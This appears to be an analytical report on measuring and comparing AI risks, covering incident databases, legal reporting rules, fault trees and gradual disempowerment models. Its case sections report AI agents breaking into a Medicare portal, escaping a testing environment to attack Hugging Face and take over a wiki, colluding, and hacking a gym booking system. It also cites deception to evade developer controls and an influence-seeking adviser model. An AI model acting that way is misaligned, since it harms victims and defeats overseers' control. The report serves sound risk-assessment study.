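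The database also uses the AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET counts a harm as AI harm only if it is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. It separates harm that happened from near misses and from "issues", where harm might still happen. It also separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a loss of privacy. CSET's full taxonomy has 70 criteria, according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025).

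Perset and colleagues' framework, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses the definitions from the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates rights. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to such harm.

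The framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the type of harm and its severity. The number of people affected and the amount of money lost are optional. Severity has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Each level reflects both whether harm happened and how bad it was or could have been. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 would therefore rank a near miss that could have killed thousands below an event that slightly injured one person.

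The OECD also runs an automated news monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service first groups articles about the same event. AI models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither, and check whether it matches an existing entry. They analyse about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD gives two daily figures for how many of these become entries, around 10 and an average of 30. Even at the lower rate, the monitor would add about 3,650 entries a year.

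MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the AI Incident Tracker covers 1,600 incidents from all years. The tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses an AI model to sort them into the subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. It also rates each incident's severity for several kinds of harm. Its five-level scale is based on CSET's work, as is the one in Saeri and colleagues' survey. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence has not been published yet.

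### What the law makes developers report

Laws set higher thresholds for reporting incidents than databases do, partly because they have a different purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that researchers generally support incident reporting but have proposed systems with different and even conflicting goals. Researchers who want to learn from mistakes would welcome thousands of near-miss reports, but that many could overwhelm officials who respond to emergencies.

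The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of the most advanced models two days to make a first report of an infrastructure disruption, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death, and 15 for the other outcomes. These deadlines reflect how quickly officials need to act, so they don't measure how bad each harm is.

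California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by deaths or financial losses in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
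- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Under California's rules, deception is the only kind of incident that counts even if no one is harmed. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's approach, allows 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027.

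Neither of the running examples fits these laws easily. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it would usually not meet any of the reporting thresholds, though a fatal attack on a hospital could qualify if the attacker used the jailbreak. Gradual disempowerment could happen without a death, a broken law or a damaged building, in which case developers would have nothing to report.

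### One breach under four schemes

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards on public models. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

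OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a similar assessment in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may have been compromised.

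The AI Incident Database has an entry for the breach. The other classifications in this table are illustrative:

| Scheme | Unit | Category | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One incident, number 1707 | Harmed parties include Services Australia and "information security" | No rating in the basic entry |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The same incident | AI system safety, or privacy and security | Probably 1 or 2 out of 5 |
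| OECD reporting framework | One series of events, or a separate incident for each system | Public interest or critical infrastructure | Hazard or incident |
| California's SB 53 | Probably nothing to report | No category fits, because nobody was hurt | Below the threshold |

The tracker's category depends partly on what the agent's user wanted. Nobody seems to have asked this agent to break in, so the breach looks like a failure of system safety. If a criminal had ordered it, the same intrusion would fall under malicious actors.

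The OECD severity depends on whether unauthorised access counts as harm in itself. The agent disrupted nothing and apparently exposed no personal data, which suggests that the event was a hazard. Someone who considers an uninvited file on a government server to be property damage would call it an incident. The failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare would be a hazard at most, and only if someone records it separately.

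A count of incidents in July would not have included the breach. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have missed the deadline by two weeks. The record of the breach depended on OpenAI searching its own logs and then deciding to tell the victim.

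### One incident or thousands

A single entry can cover many harmful acts. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* lists one incident for a phishing campaign that reportedly sent more than 270,000 fraudulent emails and one for a report by the consultancy Deloitte that contained invented references. The database's *Australian welfare recipients* lists one incident for an automated system that sent false debt notices to thousands of people. Counting emails or notices instead of incidents would produce a very different ranking.

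Counting news reports doesn't solve this problem. The debt notices have 39 news reports, which seems reasonable for such a large scandal, but the phishing campaign has only four, while the Deloitte report has five. These counts mainly measure press coverage, which is only loosely related to how many people an event hurt.

The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem, because it can record one affair as several entries. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least eight entries between 23 July and 6 September concern this affair. One of them, OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), covers a bill that American lawmakers proposed in response. Two others, both dated 28 July, describe the attack itself.

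The monitor's method explains much of this repetition. The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A scandal with weeks of new revelations can therefore produce many more entries than an equally harmful event that journalists cover once.

Some entries also combine different events. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) covers both the attack on Hugging Face and the agents' takeover of a German programming site, where they posted more than 18,000 messages. OECD's *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings* (2026) combines the agents' attacks with a general warning from over 100 technology companies. There could therefore be more events than entries.

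An assessor who wants to turn a count into an estimate of harm has to use the same unit throughout:

total harm = number of incidents × average harm per incident

If the attack on Hugging Face caused $10 million of damage, an assessor who counted the full amount for each of its eight entries would get $80 million. Dividing the damage among the entries would give the right total, but merging them first is easier.

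### Small flaws beside large harms

Entries in the same list can also differ greatly in severity. The monitor that covers the attack on Hugging Face also includes OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), about an agent that moved its owner up a waiting list. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) describes a fault that lasted about four hours and caused no reported harm beyond inconvenience.

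Other entries describe a weakness with no known victim. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) describes a flaw that researchers found and OpenAI fixed. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) covers a security company's warning that businesses were adopting AI agents faster than they could control them. Each has one entry, the same number a fatal accident might have.

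Weaknesses and near misses are worth recording because they can reveal a problem before it hurts anyone. But a count that includes them partly measures how hard researchers are looking. If a company doubled its payments for reported jailbreaks, the number of known jailbreaks would probably rise while its users became safer.

The OECD tries to separate the two kinds of entry by labelling each event as an incident or a hazard. AI models classify the news articles about an event, and the event takes the most common label. In the OECD's example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. An assessor who needs to know whether anyone was harmed should check the original reports, at least for the entries that affect the ranking most.

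### Why some categories look larger

People report some harms much more readily than others. MIT's timeline attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. A fake video of a politician is made to be seen, and journalists can show it to their readers, but a job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring system may never learn that AI was involved.

Cyberattacks that use AI are probably among the harms that records undercount. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies most of the recent incidents involving malicious actors as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and very few as cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues' expert panel, by contrast, chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern more often than any other risk. Part of the gap could be because the experts were looking ahead to more capable models. Undercounting could also contribute.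 In the running example, the hospital sees only an intruder on its network, and the evidence of the jailbreak is in the AI developer's logs. The attack could enter public records as an ordinary cyberattack, or the hospital could keep it quiet.

Rao and colleagues found a similar gap for broader risks. They compared incidents in the AI Incident Database with the risks that researchers had listed in the AI Risk Repository. Researchers concentrated on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for less than 15 per cent of incidents. Malicious use and misinformation accounted for the largest share of incidents but received less attention from researchers and developers.

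Rao and colleagues make a reasonable case that fraud deserves more attention from researchers, because it already has victims. The same figures are much weaker evidence that threats to human agency deserve less attention, since a database of news stories would contain few examples of them even if they were serious.

### Harms that leave no record

The OECD's definition can include slow harm, because an incident may be a "circumstance or series of events". But somebody still has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system and submit a report or publish an article. Gradual disempowerment gives people few occasions to do this. A ministry might rely slightly more on its AI advisers every month for ten years without any single month's change being newsworthy. CSET's requirement for a direct link would exclude most of this process even if somebody reported it.

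Environmental damage offers some evidence for this gap. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists only one incident that directly caused more than negligible environmental damage. Yet Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of catastrophic environmental harm by 2030 at 12 per cent, even with mitigations. The panel could be wrong, but the tracker is a poor way to check, because damage from electricity and water use accumulates across thousands of data centres and has no obvious date or single responsible party.

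A lack of incident reports is evidence against a harm only to the extent that the harm would have produced them. If gradual disempowerment would leave almost no reports even while it was under way, their absence is almost no evidence that it isn't happening.

Catastrophes are different, because nobody would fail to notice an event that killed a million people. Their absence is therefore real evidence, though weaker than it may seem. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is constant at *p* and each year is independent, the chance of ten years without one is:

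P(no catastrophe in 10 years) = (1 − p)¹⁰

If an incident has the same chance *p* of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of ten years without one falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 26 per cent. Ten years without an incident therefore rule out only yearly chances above about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

The panel's highest estimate is a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years, for dangerous capabilities. At that rate, ten years would pass without a catastrophe 62 per cent of the time. At the forecasters' highest estimate, 0.35 per cent over five years, the figure is 99 per cent. The past decade's lack of a catastrophe is therefore about 1.6 times as likely under the forecasters' estimate, which should move an undecided assessor only slightly towards them. Even this probably overstates the evidence, because most of those years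 came before AI agents could break into government systems.

### Where counts are useful

Incident counts are most useful for following one kind of harm over time. MIT's timeline shows that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of each year's incidents between 2021 and 2025. The definition stayed the same and the same model classified every year's incidents, so splitting or merging categories can't explain the trend. Journalists may have become more interested in AI scams, but an assessor could check this against bank or police figures.

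The share of incidents that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period, but a falling share does not necessarily mean fewer cases. If a category falls from 30 per cent of 100 incidents to 20 per cent of 200, the number of cases rises from 30 to 40.

Assessors also need to know how much AI activity there was. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* found that the number of reported incidents was increasing but that their share of all AI-related news events was stable. By September 2026, the OECD was describing that share as falling. The share can fall without AI becoming safer, because coverage of product launches and share prices can increase even if nobody uses AI more. Dividing incidents by the number of users or completed tasks would give a better rate, but companies often keep those numbers private.

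Comparing incident counts over time also requires a consistent method. The OECD changed how its monitor classifies events in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries to match. Until it finishes, a jump in the counts around that date could come from the new method. Media attention also shifts. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some rise, some fall and others come and go.

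For frequent harms, two independent records can give a rough idea of how many cases both have missed. If one record has *n*₁ cases, another has *n*₂, and *m* cases appear in both, a standard estimate of the total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one database lists 200 AI scams, another lists 150, and 50 appear in both. The estimated total is 600, of which the databases contain 300. If both rely on newspapers, they will tend to include the same prominent cases, so the true total is probably higher. A bank's fraud records would make a better second source. Assessors could use the result as a base rate for scams, but they can't do this calculation for events that have never happened.

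### Indicators for slow harms

Where harm accumulates, an assessor can measure the process instead of waiting for an incident. Climate scientists do this when they track the concentration of carbon dioxide as well as the number of floods. For gradual disempowerment, the aim is to find out how much people still influence the economy, culture and the state, and how easily they could take back tasks they have given to AI:

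| What to measure | Possible indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over the economy | Share of national income that people earn from work | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and people may own the machines |
| Influence over culture | Share of the time people spend on media that AI systems made | People may still choose and direct what AI makes |
| Influence over the state | Share of flawed AI recommendations that officials catch in a planned test | Officials may be more careful if they expect a test |
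| Dependence of the state on workers | Share of public revenue from taxes on wages | Governments can change tax rates |
| Ability to reverse course | Time an organisation needs to resume a task after switching off its AI systems | Drills may cover only easy tasks |

The planned test is better than counting how often officials reject AI advice, because a low rejection rate could mean either that officials have stopped thinking for themselves or that the advice is excellent. Adding some recommendations with known errors distinguishes between these explanations, since attentive officials would accept the good advice and still catch the errors.

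None of these indicators measures gradual disempowerment directly, but together they could test Davidson's objection that people could lose their wages and still stay in charge. The objection would gain support if wages shrank while officials kept catching errors and organisations could still switch off their AI systems, whereas a decline in all the indicators together would support Kulveit and colleagues. Assessors should decide in advance which changes would alter their estimate, because almost any single change has a harmless explanation.

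Statistical offices already collect figures on wages and taxes, but someone would have to organise the tests and drills, and current policy gives few people a reason to. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used an AI model to check about 1,000 governance documents, most of them American, against the repository's subdomains. Power centralization and economic and cultural devaluation were among the risks covered least often, while security vulnerabilities were among those covered most often.

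## Putting a broad and a narrow risk on one scale

Suppose an assessor knows how many attacks used a jailbreak last year, and how far the share of national income that people earn from work has fallen. The two figures have different units, and no formula converts one into the other. The assessor can compare the two risks only through something that both affect, such as expected losses in dollars, and only for a particular decision. The work takes six steps:

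1. Choose the decision, the frame and the horizon.
2. Trace the narrow entry forward, from the weakness to the harm.
3. Trace the broad entry backward, from its outcome to the pathways that could produce it.
4. Mark every branch that appears under both entries, or twice under one.
5. Estimate each entry's marginal contribution, the expected harm that removing it alone would prevent.
6. Carry a range through every calculation instead of a single number.

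Ziosi and colleagues note that the scope and criteria chosen at the planning stage determine which kinds of impact an assessment emphasises. In this example, a foundation compares two proposals that cost the same. One would keep the jailbreak class closed for a year. The other would train officials to run essential services without AI, so that a government could take back tasks it had handed over. All figures for both proposals are invented to show the method.

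### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers use event trees to trace forward from an initiating event, branching at each point where a safeguard could hold or fail. They use fault trees to trace backward from a harm to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) credit a 1975 study of nuclear reactors with the first large-scale use of both to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

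An event tree for the jailbreak class could have three steps, each with a probability that assumes the attacker got through the one before:

| Step | With the jailbreak class | By other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker enters the network | 10% | 8% |
| Attacker reaches critical systems | 25% | 12.5% |
| Defenders fail to stop serious damage | 40% | 40% |
| All three | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The tree also shows where the jailbreak helps. Here it doubles the attacker's chance of moving from the edge of the network to the critical systems but makes no difference at the last step. A hospital that can't fix the AI model could still separate those systems from the rest of its network.

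A fault tree joins causes with gates. An AND gate needs every cause beneath it, so the probabilities multiply. An OR gate needs only one, so it uses the earlier formula for at least one of several independent events:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

These formulas give wrong answers when two routes share a step. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of stealing a password and can then try two methods that each work half the time. Each route has a 10 per cent chance of success, and an OR gate over the two routes gives 19 per cent. But both routes fail if the attacker never gets the password, so the correct figure is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 15 per cent. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) avoid this error in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by calculating shared steps once instead of combining the totals for each path. An assessor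 can prevent the same error on a larger scale by marking the branches that a broad and a narrow entry share.

### What the jailbreak adds in a year

Suppose criminals and hostile states make 200 serious attempts a year against important networks. Each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of using this jailbreak class, and each success costs $500 million. With the success rate from the event tree, the expected loss from attacks that use the class is:

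200 × 10% × 1.0% × $500 million = $100 million a year

This is the gross figure. If the developer closed the class, the 20 attackers who would have used it would presumably try something else, with the lower success rate:

200 × 10% × 0.4% × $500 million = $40 million a year

The marginal contribution is therefore $60 million a year. It would be the full $100 million only if the attackers gave up, and it would fall to $30 million if their other routes worked 0.7 per cent of the time.

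Forgotten routes therefore make the total risk look too small and the listed weakness look too important, because its substitutes are missing. Fault trees can include a "leak" term for omitted paths. Murray, Barrett and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they may not have included every path.

The $60 million is also a yearly rate. If the developer would have found and fixed the class after six weeks anyway, the proposal would prevent only about $7 million of losses.

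### Why narrow entries do not add up

Substitution matters more when attackers have many weaknesses to choose from. Suppose there are ten independent jailbreak classes, each of which works 30 per cent of the time, and an attacker can try them all. The attacker gets the model's help unless all ten fail:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97.2%

If the developer closes one class, the attacker still has nine:

1 − 0.7⁹ = 96.0%

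The ten classes each have a marginal contribution of 1.2 percentage points, which adds up to 12 points, but closing all ten would remove all 97.2 points, assuming the attacker has no other source of help.

The benefit of each repair grows as the developer closes more classes. Closing five cuts the attacker's chance of success to 83 per cent, and closing nine cuts it to 30 per cent. Closing the last class lowers it by another 30 points, about 25 times as much as closing the first. An assessor should therefore estimate the effect of the whole programme of repairs before that of any part.

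The result also depends on the classes being independent. If all ten exploit the same underlying flaw and always work or fail together, the attacker succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Closing one class then doesn't reduce the risk, but repairing the flaw removes all 30 percentage points. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current models assume independence, seldom with any justification. Modelling the correlations takes a lot of work, because five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have 45.

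### Measures of importance

Reliability engineers have several measures of how much one component matters to a whole system. Let R be the total risk, and let pᵢ be the probability that weakness *i* works. R(pᵢ = 1) is the risk if the weakness always works, and R(pᵢ = 0) is the risk if it never does. The table applies three standard measures to one of the ten classes and to the $60 million example. In that example, pᵢ is instead the share of attempts that use the class. The figures for it are based on an assumed success rate of 0.4 per cent for the other 180 attempts, which makes the total expected loss $460 million a year.

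| Measure | Formula | One of ten classes | Dollar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | R(pᵢ = 1) − R(pᵢ = 0) | 4.0 points | $600 million |
| Fussell-Vesely importance, as a share of paths | Risk on paths that include *i*, divided by R | 31% | 22% |
| Fussell-Vesely importance, as a reduction | [R − R(pᵢ = 0)] / R | 1.2% | 13% |
| Risk reduction worth | R / R(pᵢ = 0) | 1.01 | 1.15 |

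Birnbaum importance measures how much the overall risk depends on whether the weakness works, regardless of how likely it is to work. A developer can use it to identify a class that rarely works today but would be very damaging if attackers perfected it. Multiplying it by pᵢ gives the marginal contribution, which is 1.2 points for one of the ten classes and $60 million in the dollar example.

Risk reduction worth is the risk before a perfect repair divided by the risk after it. A value of 1.01 means that closing one of the ten classes, with the other nine still open, reduces the risk by only about 1%.

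Fussell-Vesely importance has two versions. The first is the share of failures in which a given fault is present, and the second is the share that removing the fault would prevent. Engineers often use the second as a shortcut for the first, which is safe in a nuclear plant because faults there are rare. With ten faults that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, both versions give about 10 per cent. Jailbreaks can work much more often, and the two versions then give very different results. If ten classes of jailbreak each work 30 per cent of the time, each class would work in 31 per cent of the cases where the attacker succeeds, but closing it would prevent only 1.2 per cent of those successes. If a report gives a "Fussell-Vesely importance" for a jailbreak without the formula, readers can't tell which version it used.

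Shapley values divide the total among its causes, which none of these measures does. They average the effect of removing each cause over every possible order of removal. The ten classes are identical, so each gets 9.7 of the 97.2 points. This suits a developer who wants to divide the credit for closing all ten, but 9.7 points greatly overstates what closing one class would achieve today.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide the change in risk that AI causes among the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, their chance of success and the damage. These factors multiply, so the calculation uses logarithms. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled their chance of success, the risk would rise sixfold. The method would attribute 39 per cent of the increase to the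 number of attackers and 61 per cent to the higher success rate.

### How recent AI risk models handle uncertainty

The jailbreak calculation is a much simpler version of one in these two papers, which come largely from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The researchers estimate a baseline without AI, then ask how a model with a given test score would change each factor. They join the steps of an attack in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it.

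They also had to choose how finely to describe the attacks. Combining their categories of attacker, target and method gives 560 possible scenarios, from which they selected nine. Splitting a step into parts makes each part easier to estimate and shows where defences would help most. But it can leave out routes an expert would have considered when judging the step as a whole, and experts may imagine different mechanisms for the same small step. The researchers stopped dividing a step once an expert could estimate each part.

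Experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew thousands of values from these ranges and calculated the risk for each draw. This produced a spread of possible losses instead of one figure.

The ranges were wide. Nine human experts and a set of experts simulated by an AI model assessed the same ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ more than tenfold. These results suggest that, in the jailbreak example, the 200 attempts and the $500 million should have wider ranges than the success rates.

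Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their simulations, from October 2025, describe what attackers could do with models that are now old. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, which may be the most useful result for an assessor. A list based only on the success rate of attacks would miss the danger where AI mainly attracts more attackers.

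Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as one for each power of ten, when there is little history to learn from. They also warn that an AI system can create routes to failure that no one's diagram included. They compare modelling such a system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

For the jailbreak, suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that each of the four factors (the number of attempts, the share that use the class, the gain in success rate and the loss per success) is between half and double the figure above. The marginal contribution would be $3.75 million a year if all four were at the bottom of their ranges, and $960 million if all were at the top. Both extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent. If each figure is also equally likely to be too high or too low by any given multiple, the 90 per cent range for the marginal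 contribution is $15 million to $240 million a year.

### Gradual disempowerment over 25 years

The broad entry has to go through the same steps. Working backward from permanent disempowerment, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes three stages: AI systems take over important decisions, people lose real influence, and they then lose any realistic way to restore it. Delegating decisions isn't enough to disempower people permanently, since they may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the AI. The paper gives no probabilities.

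Suppose there is a 4 to 20 per cent chance that people lose most of their influence within 25 years and, if they do, a 25 to 50 per cent chance that they can't recover it. Multiplying the two low figures together, and then the two high ones, gives a 1 to 10 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment. The training programme affects the second probability, because it helps governments to take tasks back.

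It is tempting to turn the upper figure into a yearly one, so that it matches the yearly losses from the jailbreak. A constant yearly chance *p* that adds up to 10 per cent over 25 years satisfies:

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.10, so p = 1 − 0.9^(1/25) ≈ 0.42%

But gradual disempowerment would build on itself, so a constant rate doesn't fit. Suppose the yearly chance instead starts near zero and grows by the same amount every year, still reaching a total of 10 per cent after 25 years. It would then be about 0.03 per cent in the first year and 0.81 per cent in the last:

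| Period from today | Total chance if the yearly risk is constant | Total chance if the yearly risk rises steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 25 years | 10% | 10% |
| 50 years | 19% | 34% |

Two assessors could agree on the risk over the next 25 years and still differ fourfold on the risk over the next five. It is safer to keep the 25-year figure and convert the jailbreak estimate to 25 years, because the jailbreak's yearly risk is easier to treat as constant until that class of jailbreak is fixed.

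Whether an intervention seems to work can depend on the time horizon. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that focus on visible crises and gradually lose the staff and skills to question AI systems. In the simulation, human capacity falls to the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures. Two standard countermeasures, ways to contest AI decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, delay this to 25 to 35 years.

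An assessor with a 22-year horizon would conclude from this simulation that the countermeasures prevent the harm entirely, and one with a 40-year horizon would conclude that they prevent none of it. Both would miss the main benefit, a delay of about a decade or more in which people could find better countermeasures. Sahoo's figures come from a model, not from an observed decline, so they are more useful for showing how the choice of horizon changes the conclusion than for predicting dates.

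The programme's effect is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose it would cut the chance of permanent disempowerment by between 0.1 and 1 per cent of its value, so that a 10 per cent chance would become at best 9.9 per cent. The expected benefit is then:

benefit = chance of disempowerment × proportional reduction × value of what people would lose

### When the comparison gives an order

The last factor is a moral judgement as much as an estimate, because nobody can look up a price for lost influence. The table keeps the ranges for the probability and the programme's effect, and changes only the value of the loss:

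| Value of the loss | Per person alive today | Benefit of the programme | Against $15–240 million for closing the jailbreak class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | About $1 | $100,000 to $10 million | Jailbreak ranks higher |
| $1 trillion | About $120 | $10 million to $1 billion | No order |
| $100 trillion | About $12,000 | $1 billion to $100 billion | Programme ranks higher |

The two risks can be ranked only if their ranges don't overlap. Finding that they can't be ranked is still a valid result, because the foundation learns from it that more precise figures for the jailbreak wouldn't settle the order while the value of human influence remains in dispute.

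The per-person column makes that dispute easier to think about. Few people would sell humanity's say over its future for a single payment of $120 each, which suggests that the bottom row is closer to most people's values than the middle one. Someone who thinks AI systems would govern better than people could reasonably disagree, and might even count the loss of that say as a gain.

Extinction needs its own line in the estimate, because an assessor who includes it only in an average could settle the ranking without anyone noticing. Saeri and colleagues' survey and California's law imply values of between $100,000 and $20 million per death, which makes the deaths of 8 billion people worth $800 trillion to $160,000 trillion. If only one in a hundred cases of disempowerment ended in extinction, that would add between $8 trillion and $1,600 trillion to the value of the loss.

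By contrast, discounting future harm makes little difference here. At 3 per cent a year, a dollar of harm in 25 years counts as 48 cents today. Even if the assessor discounted the whole benefit of the programme by that much, the answer in each row of the table would not change.

The order in the bottom row is also fragile because it holds only if the programme helps at least a little. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an attempt to protect people's influence in one system can weaken it in another. For example, if governments tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power, but the state no longer depends on their taxes and they depend on its payments. In states that live on oil revenue, governments can become less responsive to citizens because they don't need their taxes. If the training programme could also do harm, for example by making officials confident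 enough to delegate more, the lower end of its range would fall below zero and the bottom row would give no order.

Jackson and colleagues' workshop of 22 experts supports looking for a ranking rather than an exact total. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage but still rank the same intervention as more valuable. Workshop participants also raised the concern that many current models effectively give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. This matters more for the broad risk, since analysts are likely to leave out a larger share of its pathways.

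### Can feedback fit into a calculation?

A critic could accept this arithmetic but still reject how it treats gradual disempowerment. Trees and ordinary Bayesian networks run only from causes to effects, whereas losing influence over the economy, culture or the state can cause losses in the other two that feed back into the first. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which used its money to sway both governments and public attitudes. A weaker state then regulates companies less, and they grow richer. If every loss is both a cause and an effect of the others, there may be no answer to how much harm the economic part contributes.

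The people who build these models largely accept the criticism. Murray and colleagues say that trees handle feedback less well, and they don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption. Ziosi and colleagues list the poor treatment of complex interactions and non-linear dynamics as an open problem for the field.

One way to remove the loop is to represent each system separately at each date. The state in 2030 affects the economy in 2035, which affects the state in 2040, so no arrow has to point backward. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but demanding. With three systems, two possible conditions for each and five dates, a model in which every system depends on all three at the previous date needs up to 99 probabilities, which no historical record could supply.

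System dynamics offers a more economical reply. It represents a society as quantities that rise and fall, with rules for how each affects the others. Suppose the economy, culture and the state start with no loss of human influence. Let L be the loss in each of them, in points out of 100. New delegation adds one point a year, and feedback adds or removes a fraction *g* of the existing loss:

L next year = L + 1 + g × L

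*g* is positive if losses of influence spread from system to system faster than people reverse them, and negative if people organise and win influence back faster than they lose it.

| Feedback *g* | Loss after 25 years | Later course | Loss avoided after 25 years by cutting new delegation by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5% a year | 48 points | Complete in about 37 years | 4.8 points |
| None | 25 points | Complete in 100 years | 2.5 points |
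| −5% a year | 14 points | Never exceeds 20 points | 1.4 points |

This toy model is a partial answer to the criticism. The assessor can't attribute particular points of the loss to the economy, but can run the model with and without an intervention. The difference is the intervention's marginal effect, as $60 million was for the jailbreak.

In the model, the main disagreement is over the sign of the feedback, *g*, which alone separates permanent decline from a limited setback. The same policy is more than three times as effective in the first row as in the last. Jedlička's complaint that these scenarios leave out resistance amounts to saying that they include only positive values of *g*. Jedlička also points out that people act on what they expect, as depositors do when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a sound bank. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could start the backlash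 that prevents it, so *g* might change suddenly, and partly because of the assessment itself.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies the same idea to one person and an AI adviser. The person either follows the advice, with some probability, or does what they would have done anyway. Reliance grows with use and fades with disuse, so an adviser that seeks influence can give up some now to gain more later. The paper calls its rule for reliance "deliberately a caricature". It leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan, which is a small-scale version of the resistance Jedlička finds missing. For example, a driver might infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and pick another road.

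Indicators could eventually replace the invented values. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. An assessor could estimate *g* by checking whether a fall in human influence over one system regularly precedes a fall in human influence over another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes similar methods for military AI, such as forecasting from a series of measurements, but warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

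The reply therefore works for comparing whole interventions but not for dividing the harm among the economy, culture and the state. The result also depends on the direction of the feedback. If the training programme ranks higher with both positive and negative values of *g*, the foundation can rely on that ranking. If it ranks higher only with positive values, the foundation has to judge whether people will fight back.

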